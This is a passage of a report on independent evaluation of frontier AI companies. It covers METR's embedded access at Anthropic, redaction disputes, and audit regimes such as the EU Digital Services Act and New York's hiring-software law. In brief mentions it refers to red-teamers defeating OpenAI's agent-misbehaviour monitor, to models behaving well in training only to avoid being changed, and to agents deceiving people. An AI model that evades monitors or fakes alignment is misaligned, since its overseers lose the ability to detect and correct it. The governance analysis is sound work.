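Amodei made his promise on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Cotra, it followed a "wave of misalignment incidents", after which Anthropic and OpenAI reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. METR had investigated one of these incidents, which involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes Amodei as urging the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models".

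Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has slowed down, because it can train a model and use it internally for months before releasing it, or never release it at all. In the passage that Gyges reproduces, Amodei asks every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check that the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei considered this the key step in verifying any promise to slow down, and he committed Anthropic to it without waiting for the other companies.

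He also said that evaluators should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that they should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). Both phrases protect the evaluators' conclusions, but neither clearly stops a company from removing the facts that support them.

By mid-October Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep a pledge worded that way by hiring one evaluator, showing it very little and publishing nothing.

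The administration did not seem inclined to ask for more. In September a White House official told Curi that the leading companies needed to agree on what they wanted, and that they could hold back their own models if they thought the situation was so dire. Some officials also thought the existing evaluators were too close to the companies, though there was no obvious replacement. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies review each other's models, but fierce competition between them made that seem unlikely.

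### The talks over publication

On 13 October Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the discussions, that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators working inside one company might take what they learned to another. Both were potential candidates for very large share offerings, so they had more to lose than usual from a leak or a bad report.

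One proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators as they worked. That might prevent theft, but it would make frank conversation with staff much harder. In 2025 METR had arranged to speak privately with Anthropic employees who had not seen the company's official answers, and such an interview loses most of its value if a colleague is listening.

Another proposal would have barred evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This is easier to defend, since an evaluator must have been inside both companies to carry secrets between them. But METR has about 35 employees, according to Gyges, and placing six in each of the four companies that took part in its spring pilot would take 24 of them. If the ban applied to whole organisations rather than individuals, METR could work inside only one company at a time, and nobody on its staff could compare that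 company's safeguards with a rival's first-hand.

The companies had some reason to worry about security, since a small nonprofit that holds the secrets of several rival companies is an attractive target. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys earlier in the year and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. The key was for models that were already public, and METR believed that the attackers had reached nothing sensitive.

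Better security would not have settled the whole argument. A person who knew about past dealings with the companies told Reuters that the information the companies guard most closely can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. If a company discovered a training method that made its models much better at AI research, a competitor would pay a great deal for the details, which may also be the best evidence of how soon the models could become dangerous. A contract that protects trade secrets and promises full disclosure of risks leaves it unclear how to handle those details.

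### Anthropic's terms of 15 October

Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes reports that the team consisted of six METR employees, and that Anthropic gave them company equipment, workspace and access to its internal tools. Akinai (2026), a Japanese news report on the announcement, adds that they could use these tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic had no veto over publication. Anthropic could still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

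Anthropic said it did not make everything public because some information could help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". It hoped evaluators would come to understand its systems as well as it did, and then give the public evidence and reasoned conclusions.

METR had posted its own transparency policy the day before. METR wants to be able to disclose that a company has used its right to redact, and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. Such disclosure would give the company a reason to redact sparingly.

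METR did its other work at Anthropic that autumn under different terms. Its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 and the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues began before the announcement.

| METR's work at Anthropic | What METR could see | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, published 1 September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, one staff interview, and ten working days with the model and its visible reasoning | Could review and edit the summary |
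| Embedded team, announced 15 October | Internal tools and systems, almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team | No veto; could require redaction of certain sensitive findings |
| Review of Anthropic's claims about misalignment, published 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto publication or redact any part |
| Assessment of research speed, published 5 November | About eleven weeks of internal data, and staff interviews | Could redact any non-public information |

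The October announcement also set conditions for the evaluators. They need to be financially independent of the company and know how tests can mislead, for example when a model behaves well in training only to avoid being changed. They also should not depend on the company operationally. It is debatable whether METR meets this last condition, since its research uses free tokens from companies that include Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

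Anthropic also named SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. It was in early discussions with Hugging Face and others. Having several evaluators adds skills that METR lacks and makes the arrangement less dependent on one small organisation, but it also makes each evaluator easier to replace. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

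### OpenAI's shorter projects

As far as is known, OpenAI has given METR access for separate projects. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June, and in August it published its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. On 22 October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to catch its own agents misbehaving. They found several new vulnerabilities, as METR had at Anthropic in March using the same method.

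Three weeks is a reasonable length for testing whether a monitor can be fooled. The best way to find out is to try to fool it, and doing so reveals specific faults that engineers can repair, much like the security faults that First Base found in DeepMind's Streams. But evaluators who visit briefly for one task are unlikely to notice a problem elsewhere in the company. Amodei had proposed evaluators who would stay and learn of incidents as they happened.

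In September, OpenAI also published a plan for companies to report incidents publicly, with outside auditors taking part in the more complex cases. Curi notes that the plan is voluntary. Henry Papadatos, director of SaferAI, told her that the companies' efforts were good but "only based on their goodwill", which he did not think was enough.

### How fast Anthropic is speeding up

METR recommends that outsiders examine an AI company's internal incidents for signs of worse misalignment, find out whether its agents could do serious harm undetected, and measure how much AI is speeding up its research. The assessment of 5 November dealt with the third. That quantity also mattered most for Amodei's essay, because a company that promises to slow down is making a commitment about its speed.

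*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes METR's work with Anthropic in detail. Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from its training runs, and time with researchers who could explain the numbers. This was more than METR had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and had no access to them. It kept sole control of its methods and conclusions.

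The main calculation used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Anthropic also told METR when each model became available to most of its employees, so METR could place models the company never released on the same timeline as released ones. METR then compared how quickly scores rose before and after October 2025.

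In METR's main analysis, the later pace was about 1.9 times the earlier one, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The result also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed. Estimates under other assumptions range from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The benchmarks alone are therefore compatible with anything from hardly any acceleration to a near tripling of the pace.

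METR had other evidence, some of it secret, and most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Chan and Huamani simplify the finding to twice as fast as a year earlier, which hides a possible weakness in the comparison. Anthropic's progress had been relatively slow for a while before late 2025, and a slow baseline makes later progress look faster. However, the newest unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump.

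Staff interviewed by METR gave different explanations for the faster pace. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Faster individual work also doesn't speed up research by the same amount, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the computers to run it, and then learn nothing useful.

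METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It thought that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but its subjective estimate was that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October 2026. Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure. On the simplest reading of METR's estimate, if the pace had exactly doubled, it would have risen to about 1.2 times its old level without AI.

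The assessment also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In its public risk report in August, the company wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, but by a factor of less than two. In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that a figure above two seemed "plausible". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

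Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its central estimate, but few readers would have guessed how close that estimate was to the threshold. METR could spot the problem because it had read both the public and private versions, which is perhaps the autumn's best example of how access can benefit the public. But METR needed Anthropic's permission to explain the problem, because the private version was the kind of material Anthropic had the right to remove.

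The difference had some practical importance. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said those models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A warning threshold is useful only if somebody notices when the company reaches it, and a reader of the public report would have had little reason to think it had.

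### What Anthropic removed

METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for reaching them. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some of the removed evidence was hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to hide.

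Readers therefore have the benchmark analysis in some detail, along with the interviews and the polls, but this evidence is consistent with a wide range of answers. METR narrowed that range partly by using evidence that nobody else can see, and it acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its policy on severe risks, replied on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. According to Brinsa, METR recorded this reasoning without endorsing it.

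The cuts look like an attempt to keep useful methods from competitors, and there is little sign that Anthropic was hiding a worse answer. It let METR publish a conclusion that was awkward for a company whose chief executive had just asked everyone to slow down, even while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. It also let METR correct the impression left by its August report. But this is an inference from Anthropic's behaviour, because readers can't check the missing passages.

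The cuts were much heavier than in METR's spring pilot, where METR could state that the report noted every omission important to its conclusions. The subject probably explains part of the difference, because a company can usually admit that its agents sometimes deceive people without teaching its rivals anything, while explaining why its research has sped up would come close to telling them how to do the same.

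### Which terms applied in November

Under its October terms, Anthropic could require redactions of certain sensitive findings. In November it had a much broader right to redact any non-public information, most likely because the November assessment began under an older agreement. METR started receiving data on 12 August, two months before the announcement, and Anthropic had given itself the same broad right in the spring pilot. Jurkovic and colleagues expected different terms to govern METR's later work.

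The older agreement may not explain everything, because METR tied its right to disclose the redactions to the policy it had posted on 14 October. The two sides could have combined a new rule about disclosure with an old rule about redactions. By November, Anthropic also no longer had a veto, though the October review was still subject to one.

It isn't clear that the narrower terms would have kept much of the evidence from being cut. In October Anthropic had given "compute or training information" as its example of commercially sensitive material, and much of what METR collected was about training. The company said it made the November cuts because the details could help other developers go faster, which would also count as commercial sensitivity. A shorter list of reasons for redaction protects readers only if the reasons are narrow, and commercial sensitivity is very broad at a company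 whose main product is its research.

### Evidence that also helps rivals

Six weeks before the November assessment, Cotra argued that evaluators should publish their evidence as well as their opinions. She thought companies' safety claims were still too vague to verify, and that the field first needed concrete evidence about the risks and what companies were doing to manage them. Outside scientists would still have to trust that an organisation like METR was not lying, but they could use the published evidence to reach their own conclusions on difficult scientific questions instead of having to trust its judgment.

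Cotra expected three benefits from this. Companies could learn from one another's safety work, which they follow mainly through public documents. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from going fast, could join the debate over standards. And the public could judge the evaluators, making it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones. She conceded that some redaction was unavoidable. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, for instance, described its methods but omitted its prompts and code. Even so, she thought a careful reader could interpret that report about as well as she could.

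Nobody outside METR and Anthropic could claim that about the November assessment. It also shows a conflict in Cotra's argument, because the first benefit on her list is very close to the harm Anthropic wanted to avoid. She wants companies to describe their work in enough detail for competitors to copy it. That is desirable for a better way of monitoring agents, but much less so for a way of training the next model in half the time.

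Anthropic has a stronger case for secrecy here than the phrase "trade secrets" suggests. If the main danger is that companies are racing, then keeping secret the methods that help them race faster benefits everyone, not just Anthropic's shareholders. But Anthropic also benefits commercially from the secrecy and decides how far it should go. METR's judgment that the redacted evidence was informative has no bearing on whether releasing it would have been dangerous, and METR had no way to take a disagreement to anyone else.

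A second evaluator could help with this. In Gujarat, engineers repeated a fifth of the auditors' readings, and the auditors reported much more honestly. Anthropic already works with more than one evaluator. It could let a second one read the unredacted evidence and publish a page on whether they reached the same conclusion. Readers would still not see the evidence, but they would no longer rely on one team's opinion of it. The independent mediator that Brundage and colleagues propose would address the separate question of whether each cut was necessary.

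The same problem would arise with any agreement among companies to slow down. Anthropic's competitors would want to know that it was keeping its promise, and the November assessment suggests that they may need evidence Anthropic will not let them see to be confident that it was. They would have to trust evaluators who had worked inside every company. That might work, but it would depend heavily on the evaluators' reputation for independence.

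### Friends, numbers and revocable access

Gyges thinks METR has no such independence from Anthropic. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and Gyges believes this understates the problem. One of the essay's examples is Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work. He now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and Coefficient Giving had funded that programme. Gyges suspects the money was always likely to end up at METR, but admits to having no proof.

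Curi reports a similar connection at OpenAI. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that he joined the board after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work for METR.

AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at a frontier company are well suited to evaluating its models. That is a good reason for METR to hire them, but not to let them review a recent employer or a close friend. Gyges suggested that METR hire an accounting firm to examine its conflicts of interest and publish the results. This seems sensible even if one rejects the rest of the essay, since METR could do it without any company's permission.

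The essay is partly right that there are too few evaluators. Anthropic employs thousands of people, and Gyges doubts that METR could even record what they do, let alone check it. But auditors take samples, and a company that does not know which records they will read has a reason to keep all of them in order. Anthropic found its fourth break-in while preparing transcripts for METR, before METR had looked at anything. Still, the November assessment took about eleven weeks and answered one of the three questions that METR considers essential. Six people could not cover all three continuously, and other companies may want evaluators too.

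Gyges's remaining objection is that METR's staff know Anthropic can throw them out if they "don't play nice". The essay appeared a month before the October terms, which removed the company's veto over publication but did not legally require it to let METR stay. METR had admitted after its spring pilot that its need for good relations with companies affected what it contested and what it left out, and working in the company's building gives it more to lose.

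Gyges wanted Anthropic to sign a contract that gave an auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish. A company could grant some of these powers without any new law. It could promise a long notice period before ending the evaluators' access, let them announce and explain the ending, and have an arbitrator decide disputes during the notice period. Pymetrics accepted a 90-day notice period for an audit that lasted only four months. Anthropic could still remove an evaluator over a harsh report under such terms, but doing so would be slow and embarrassing.

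### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei wrote that embedded evaluation "has precedent in the banking industry", where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The comparison is fair as a description of daily work. Someone in the building every week learns which documents exist, can ask a follow-up question the same day, and may notice that staff describe a problem differently to each other than to visitors. A reviewer who receives a finished report by email can do little of this.

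Gyges calls the analogy a lie intended to sabotage real regulation. That accusation goes well beyond the evidence, because Amodei claimed only that the arrangement had a precedent, not that METR would have a regulator's powers. But readers could easily think it would, and the powers are very different. METR can publish a report, whereas bank examiners have a legal right of entry and work for an agency that can order a bank to stop a risky practice, fine it, remove its managers or refer suspected crimes to prosecutors.

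METR is freer to publish than a bank examiner, whose reports on individual banks are normally confidential. An examiner's agency can act on a confidential finding, but METR's findings have an effect only if other people learn of them and respond. Anthropic therefore weakens METR's only power when it redacts evidence. The November assessment was kept secret, as bank examinations are, but METR had none of a bank supervisor's authority to act on it.

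Banks also have to meet written standards, such as a minimum amount of capital, that examiners can check them against. Cotra argues that nothing comparable exists for the risk of losing control of AI. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal oversight that also borrows from bank supervision, suggests a different order from Amodei's. Anthropic has started with the examiners, but under this proposal the government would first define levels of hazard and the safeguards each requires. Examiners inside the companies would then check the safeguards, and companies that hid known risks would face penalties.

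There is a case for placing evaluators inside companies before setting enforceable standards. Nobody yet knows which standards would be worth enforcing, and people who spend a year inside a frontier company are more likely to find out than people who rely on its public statements. For example, METR's finding that Anthropic may have crossed its own warning threshold in July is useful to anyone writing a threshold that a company can't interpret in its own favor.

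Legal powers would not fix everything Gyges complains about either. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses at the bank but had not done enough to make it fix them quickly. Those supervisors had authority that METR lacks, and the bank could not dismiss them. If the US government hired METR's six evaluators, they would still have the same friends, even though Anthropic could no longer end their access.

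## Audits required by law, and proposals for frontier AI

Since 2024, the largest online platforms in the European Union have had to undergo an outside audit every year. The platforms choose and pay their auditors, as Gujarat's factories did under the old rules, and X has replaced an auditor that criticised it. New York City has required audits of hiring software since July 2023, but leaves employers to decide whether the law covers the software they use. Neither law was written for frontier AI, and the laws that the EU, California and New York State have since passed for frontier AI do not require an outside audit of the whole company.

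### Article 37 of the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act sets out the duties of online services. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which the European Commission designates by name. Under Article 37, these services must pay for an independent audit at least once a year, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties on matters such as illegal content, advertising and the protection of children. The broadest duties, in Articles 34 and 35, are to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or public health.

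On paper, auditors have better access than any voluntary panel has had. The company must give them access to all relevant data and its premises, answer their questions and not obstruct their work. To protect their independence, the law says an auditor cannot have sold the company other services on the same subject in the previous year, and its fee cannot depend on the result.

For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Any opinion other than positive must include specific recommendations and a timetable, according to the text quoted in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023). The company then has a month to reply in an "audit implementation report". According to *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), the company must take the measures needed to implement the recommendations, but it can reject one if it explains why and describes what it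 will do instead.

The company must publish the audit and its reply. It may remove confidential material from the public versions, but it must send the full text to the Commission and explain the cuts. When Anthropic removed evidence from METR's November assessment, no regulator had a similar right to see what had been cut.

Article 37 will soon apply to OpenAI, a leading AI developer. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, after OpenAI declared 159.1 million users in the EU. *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (Rijo, 2026) gives the end of December as the deadline for compliance, so nobody has audited ChatGPT under the act yet. The audits will cover ChatGPT's search function, according to *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). They don't seem to cover OpenAI's unreleased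 models or how it decides whether to release them.

### Two rounds of results, and part of a third

Nineteen services published audits in the first round, in late 2024, and all except Wikipedia received at least one negative opinion. In the second round, a year later, 21 services had reported, and 19 of them received at least one negative opinion. These figures come from Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, which draws on an analysis by the accounting firm KPMG.

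The results for individual duties look better. KPMG (2026) calculated that positive opinions rose from 72% to 79% between the two rounds, while negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. The companies may have fixed what the auditors criticised, but the change could have other causes. KPMG's three categories add up to 100% in both rounds, so the figures apparently leave out duties on which auditors declined to give an opinion. A company's results would therefore improve if its auditor declined to give an opinion on duties the company had previously failed. The second round also included services audited for the first time. KPMG is itself one of the auditors, so it has an interest in the system appearing to work.

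Companies began publishing the third round of reports in late November 2026, and not all are out yet. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that most companies now compare their protection of children with the Commission's July 2025 guidelines. Snapchat, for example, added the recruitment of children into crime to its list of risks. The auditors had little to do with this, since the companies were responding to the regulator's guidelines.

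An audit may achieve little by itself, as Pornhub's case shows. Pornhub again refused to check ages across its site, arguing that doing so would push people towards less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

### The auditor that X replaced

FTI had also carried out the first audit of X, formerly Twitter. According to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, FTI was the only auditor in that round to give a negative opinion on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation algorithms and advertising affected those risks. At one point X claimed to have a separate assessment of the risks from its use of data, but could not produce it.

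X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, arguing that the Commission was already investigating the same matters and might disagree with FTI. For the second round it hired BDO instead, which gave no opinion on the duties under investigation. As Albert acknowledges, the law does not require a company to keep its auditor, and some other EU rules require companies to change auditors to protect independence. X may have had ordinary reasons for the switch, but auditors who saw it will have noticed that FTI, the most critical firm of the first round, lost X as a client.

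BDO was following guidance from an industry group whose members also include EY, Deloitte and KPMG. Those three firms carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. The group advises auditors in many cases not to give an opinion on a duty that the Commission is investigating, because the Commission may have evidence they have not seen. Albert suspects auditors also fear being sued if the Commission later contradicts them. In the first round, EY gave no opinion on Facebook's compliance with 14 provisions of the act, including the main ones on systemic risk.

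Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, finds no legal basis for these gaps. An auditor's job is to reach a view on the evidence it has, and EY itself said that Facebook had cooperated fully. The practice also means that the public gets no independent opinion on the matters that most worry the regulator, even though FTI had shown that an auditor could give one.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for misleading users with its verification badges and for transparency failures. It can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The Commission bases its decisions on its own findings, and it was then still investigating X's compliance with the duties that FTI had said X was breaching, so it is hard to tell whether the audit contributed to the fine.

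### Passing by the company's own definitions

Many of the act's duties are vaguely worded. For example, a platform must suspend people who "frequently" post obviously illegal content. Holznagel expected auditors to explain how they interpreted such words, and then check whether the company had met that standard. EY instead copied out the law and added Facebook's own definition where it had one, such as seven violations in a year for "frequently". Under its contract with Meta, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation, so it was partly auditing Facebook against Facebook's own reading of the law.

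The hiring audits had the same problem, because the company chose the question, but here the law was supposed to have settled it. The results are also hard to compare across companies. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* looked at one duty, letting users label posts as advertising, on eight platforms. The auditors interpreted the duty differently and tested it with different degrees of rigour, but found all eight platforms compliant.

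Holznagel also found little sign that auditors had used the platforms much themselves. EY, for example, described inspecting "a submission" to check that Facebook confirms receipt when somebody reports illegal content. On systemic risk, the auditors mostly checked that the company had followed a procedure and kept the paperwork, and rarely asked whether it had identified the right risks.

The audits' weak coverage of algorithms is the most worrying gap for anyone who hopes to audit AI companies this way. In its report on YouTube, EY stated that it gave no opinion or assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". It explained that algorithms may contain bias and may not work as intended, but these risks seem more like a reason to examine them. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements. Article 37 asks for a "reasonable level of assurance", as *Law and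 the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) notes, but EY's report gives very little assurance about the part of YouTube that decides what people watch.

The auditors had some excuse for being cautious in the first year, because nobody had audited such duties before and the Commission had published few standards. But FTI worked under the same law and was tougher. For instance, it ran readability tests on X's terms of service to decide whether they were in plain language. So the large accounting firms were cautious at least partly by choice.

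### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion. Each year the employer must hire an independent auditor to check the tool for bias. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

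The audit measures how often the tool selects people from each group, or gives them a high score, and divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, as the four-fifths rule does. It must also compare groups defined by both sex and race, such as Black women. The auditors of pymetrics had agreed not to make that comparison. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a very poor result and keep using the tool, though someone could sue under a different law.

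*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city's rules also don't specify how auditors get access to the tool or what evidence they should collect. This gap matters because most employers rent their software from vendors, who hold the code and training data but have no duties under the law. Pymetrics had voluntarily given its auditors more access than New York's law guarantees.

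### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked what employers had published a few months after the law took effect. In the autumn of 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then verified what the students found and wrote to employers to ask what the search had missed. Of the 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice, including 11 that had posted both. The rates were only slightly higher among the 267 employers with jobs open in the city at the time, of which 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

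The study does not show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than anything else, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of human staff. Two employers could therefore use identical software, and only one of them would need an audit. Each employer judges for itself whether the law covers its use of a tool, and outsiders can't see how much weight a recruiter gives to a score.

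So a missing audit might mean that the employer used no such tool, or used one but believed the law did not apply. The employer might also have been looking for an auditor, posted the audit somewhere the students did not find, or hidden a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count only the employers that comply. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' letter, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

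The results in the published audits were suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 ratios were below the four-fifths line. Auditors in a companion study said that, in their experience, many tools on the market fall below it, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. Employers have a financial motive to hide a bad audit. A year of the maximum daily fine comes to $547,500, and a published ratio of 0.7 could help someone bring a discrimination case that costs far more. Wright and colleagues could not prove that employers were withholding bad results, but before the students began, one employer had taken down an audit with ratios below the line.

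A larger collection of audits led to similar conclusions. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours finding 116 audits published by November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. An industry report had found that more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants, though much of that software may fall outside the law. Most of the published results were consistent with the four-fifths rule, but many applicants had not stated their race or sex, and counting them could have made the results inconsistent with it. Some employers also replaced each old audit with the new one, which makes it hard to see whether a tool is getting fairer.

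The law may still have changed some employers' behaviour. One told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York. The researchers think the law's most likely benefit is making employers consider whether they need such a tool at all. But neither they nor the city could tell whether discrimination had fallen.

### The comptroller's check on the enforcers

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law in its first two years. The comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer protection department had found one problem in what 32 companies had published, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential breaches in the same material.

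The department mostly waited for complaints, a poor way to enforce this law because applicants rarely know that software rejected them. Complaining was also difficult. When the comptroller's staff called the city's helpline about hiring software, it misdirected 75% of their calls. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing companies and asking to see their tools at work.

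These are failures of enforcement more than of auditing, and a better-run department could correct many of them. But it could not stop employers from deciding for themselves whether they need an audit, because the rules allow it. Wright and colleagues propose defining the tools by what they do, regardless of how employers say they use them, and having everyone publish in one public register. Article 37 does not leave the decision to the companies, because the Commission names the services that need an audit.

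### The law on frontier AI in December 2026

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce those rules since August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must test them and reduce serious risks. The Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. But the act does not require a yearly outside audit like the one in Article 37 of the Digital Services Act.

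The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the act, goes further. Signatories agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their riskiest models, in addition to internal testing. The main exceptions are for models that are as safe as one already assessed and for companies that searched early but could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is realistic because there are few evaluators, but a company that does not want outside testing has little reason to search hard. Signing is also voluntary, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

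California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that covers, among other things, how they use outside assessors. When they release a new model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved, though a company that used none could comply by saying so. A company that redacts these documents must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of material it removed and why, and must keep the full version for five years. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly independent audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

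New York State's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, and it too centres on published safety frameworks and incident reports. It also creates a state office to oversee developers but, like California's law, does not require an audit.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Outside check on frontier AI |
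|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | In force | Yearly audit, but only of designated services such as ChatGPT's search function |
| EU AI Act | In force | The Commission may evaluate a model or appoint experts |
| EU code of practice | In use, but voluntary | Outside evaluators test the riskiest models, with exceptions |
| California SB 53 | In force | None required; companies disclose their use of outside evaluators |
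| New York RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 | No audit required; a state office oversees developers |
| FRONTIER Act and MONITOR Act | Proposed in Congress | Evaluations under a federal regulator |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress | Government evaluators inside companies |

### Three proposals in Congress

The United States has no federal law of this kind. By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which Transformer compared that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

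In the House, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This would give the regulator a veto, which Axon's and Google's advisers never had, and a company could not remove that veto by dissolving a board.

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties by acting in unintended ways, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

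Government evaluators would be much closer than METR to the bank examiners Amodei invoked, and a company could not replace them with a more lenient team, as X was free to do. But the public might learn less from them. If their findings stayed confidential, as bank examiners' findings usually do, outsiders would have to judge the regulator by its actions. New York's experience shows the risk in that, since it took a second public body to discover how little the first had noticed. The White House accord, by contrast, is voluntary and gives the government no such powers.

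### Four levels of assurance

Most of these laws are vague about how much confidence an audit should give. Brundage and colleagues define four levels and propose that auditors state which one each audit reached, so that readers know what the auditors could and could not have detected.

| Level | What the auditors do | What they might be able to report | What could still escape them |
|---|---|---|---|
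| 1. Limited | Test one system for a few weeks or months and read selected documents | They found no sign that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to bring out; practice that differs from the documents |
| 2. Moderate | Spend months on several systems, interview staff and repeat some of the company's tests | The company's test results were accurate and it followed its own release procedure | Problems in areas they did not sample; long-running concealment |
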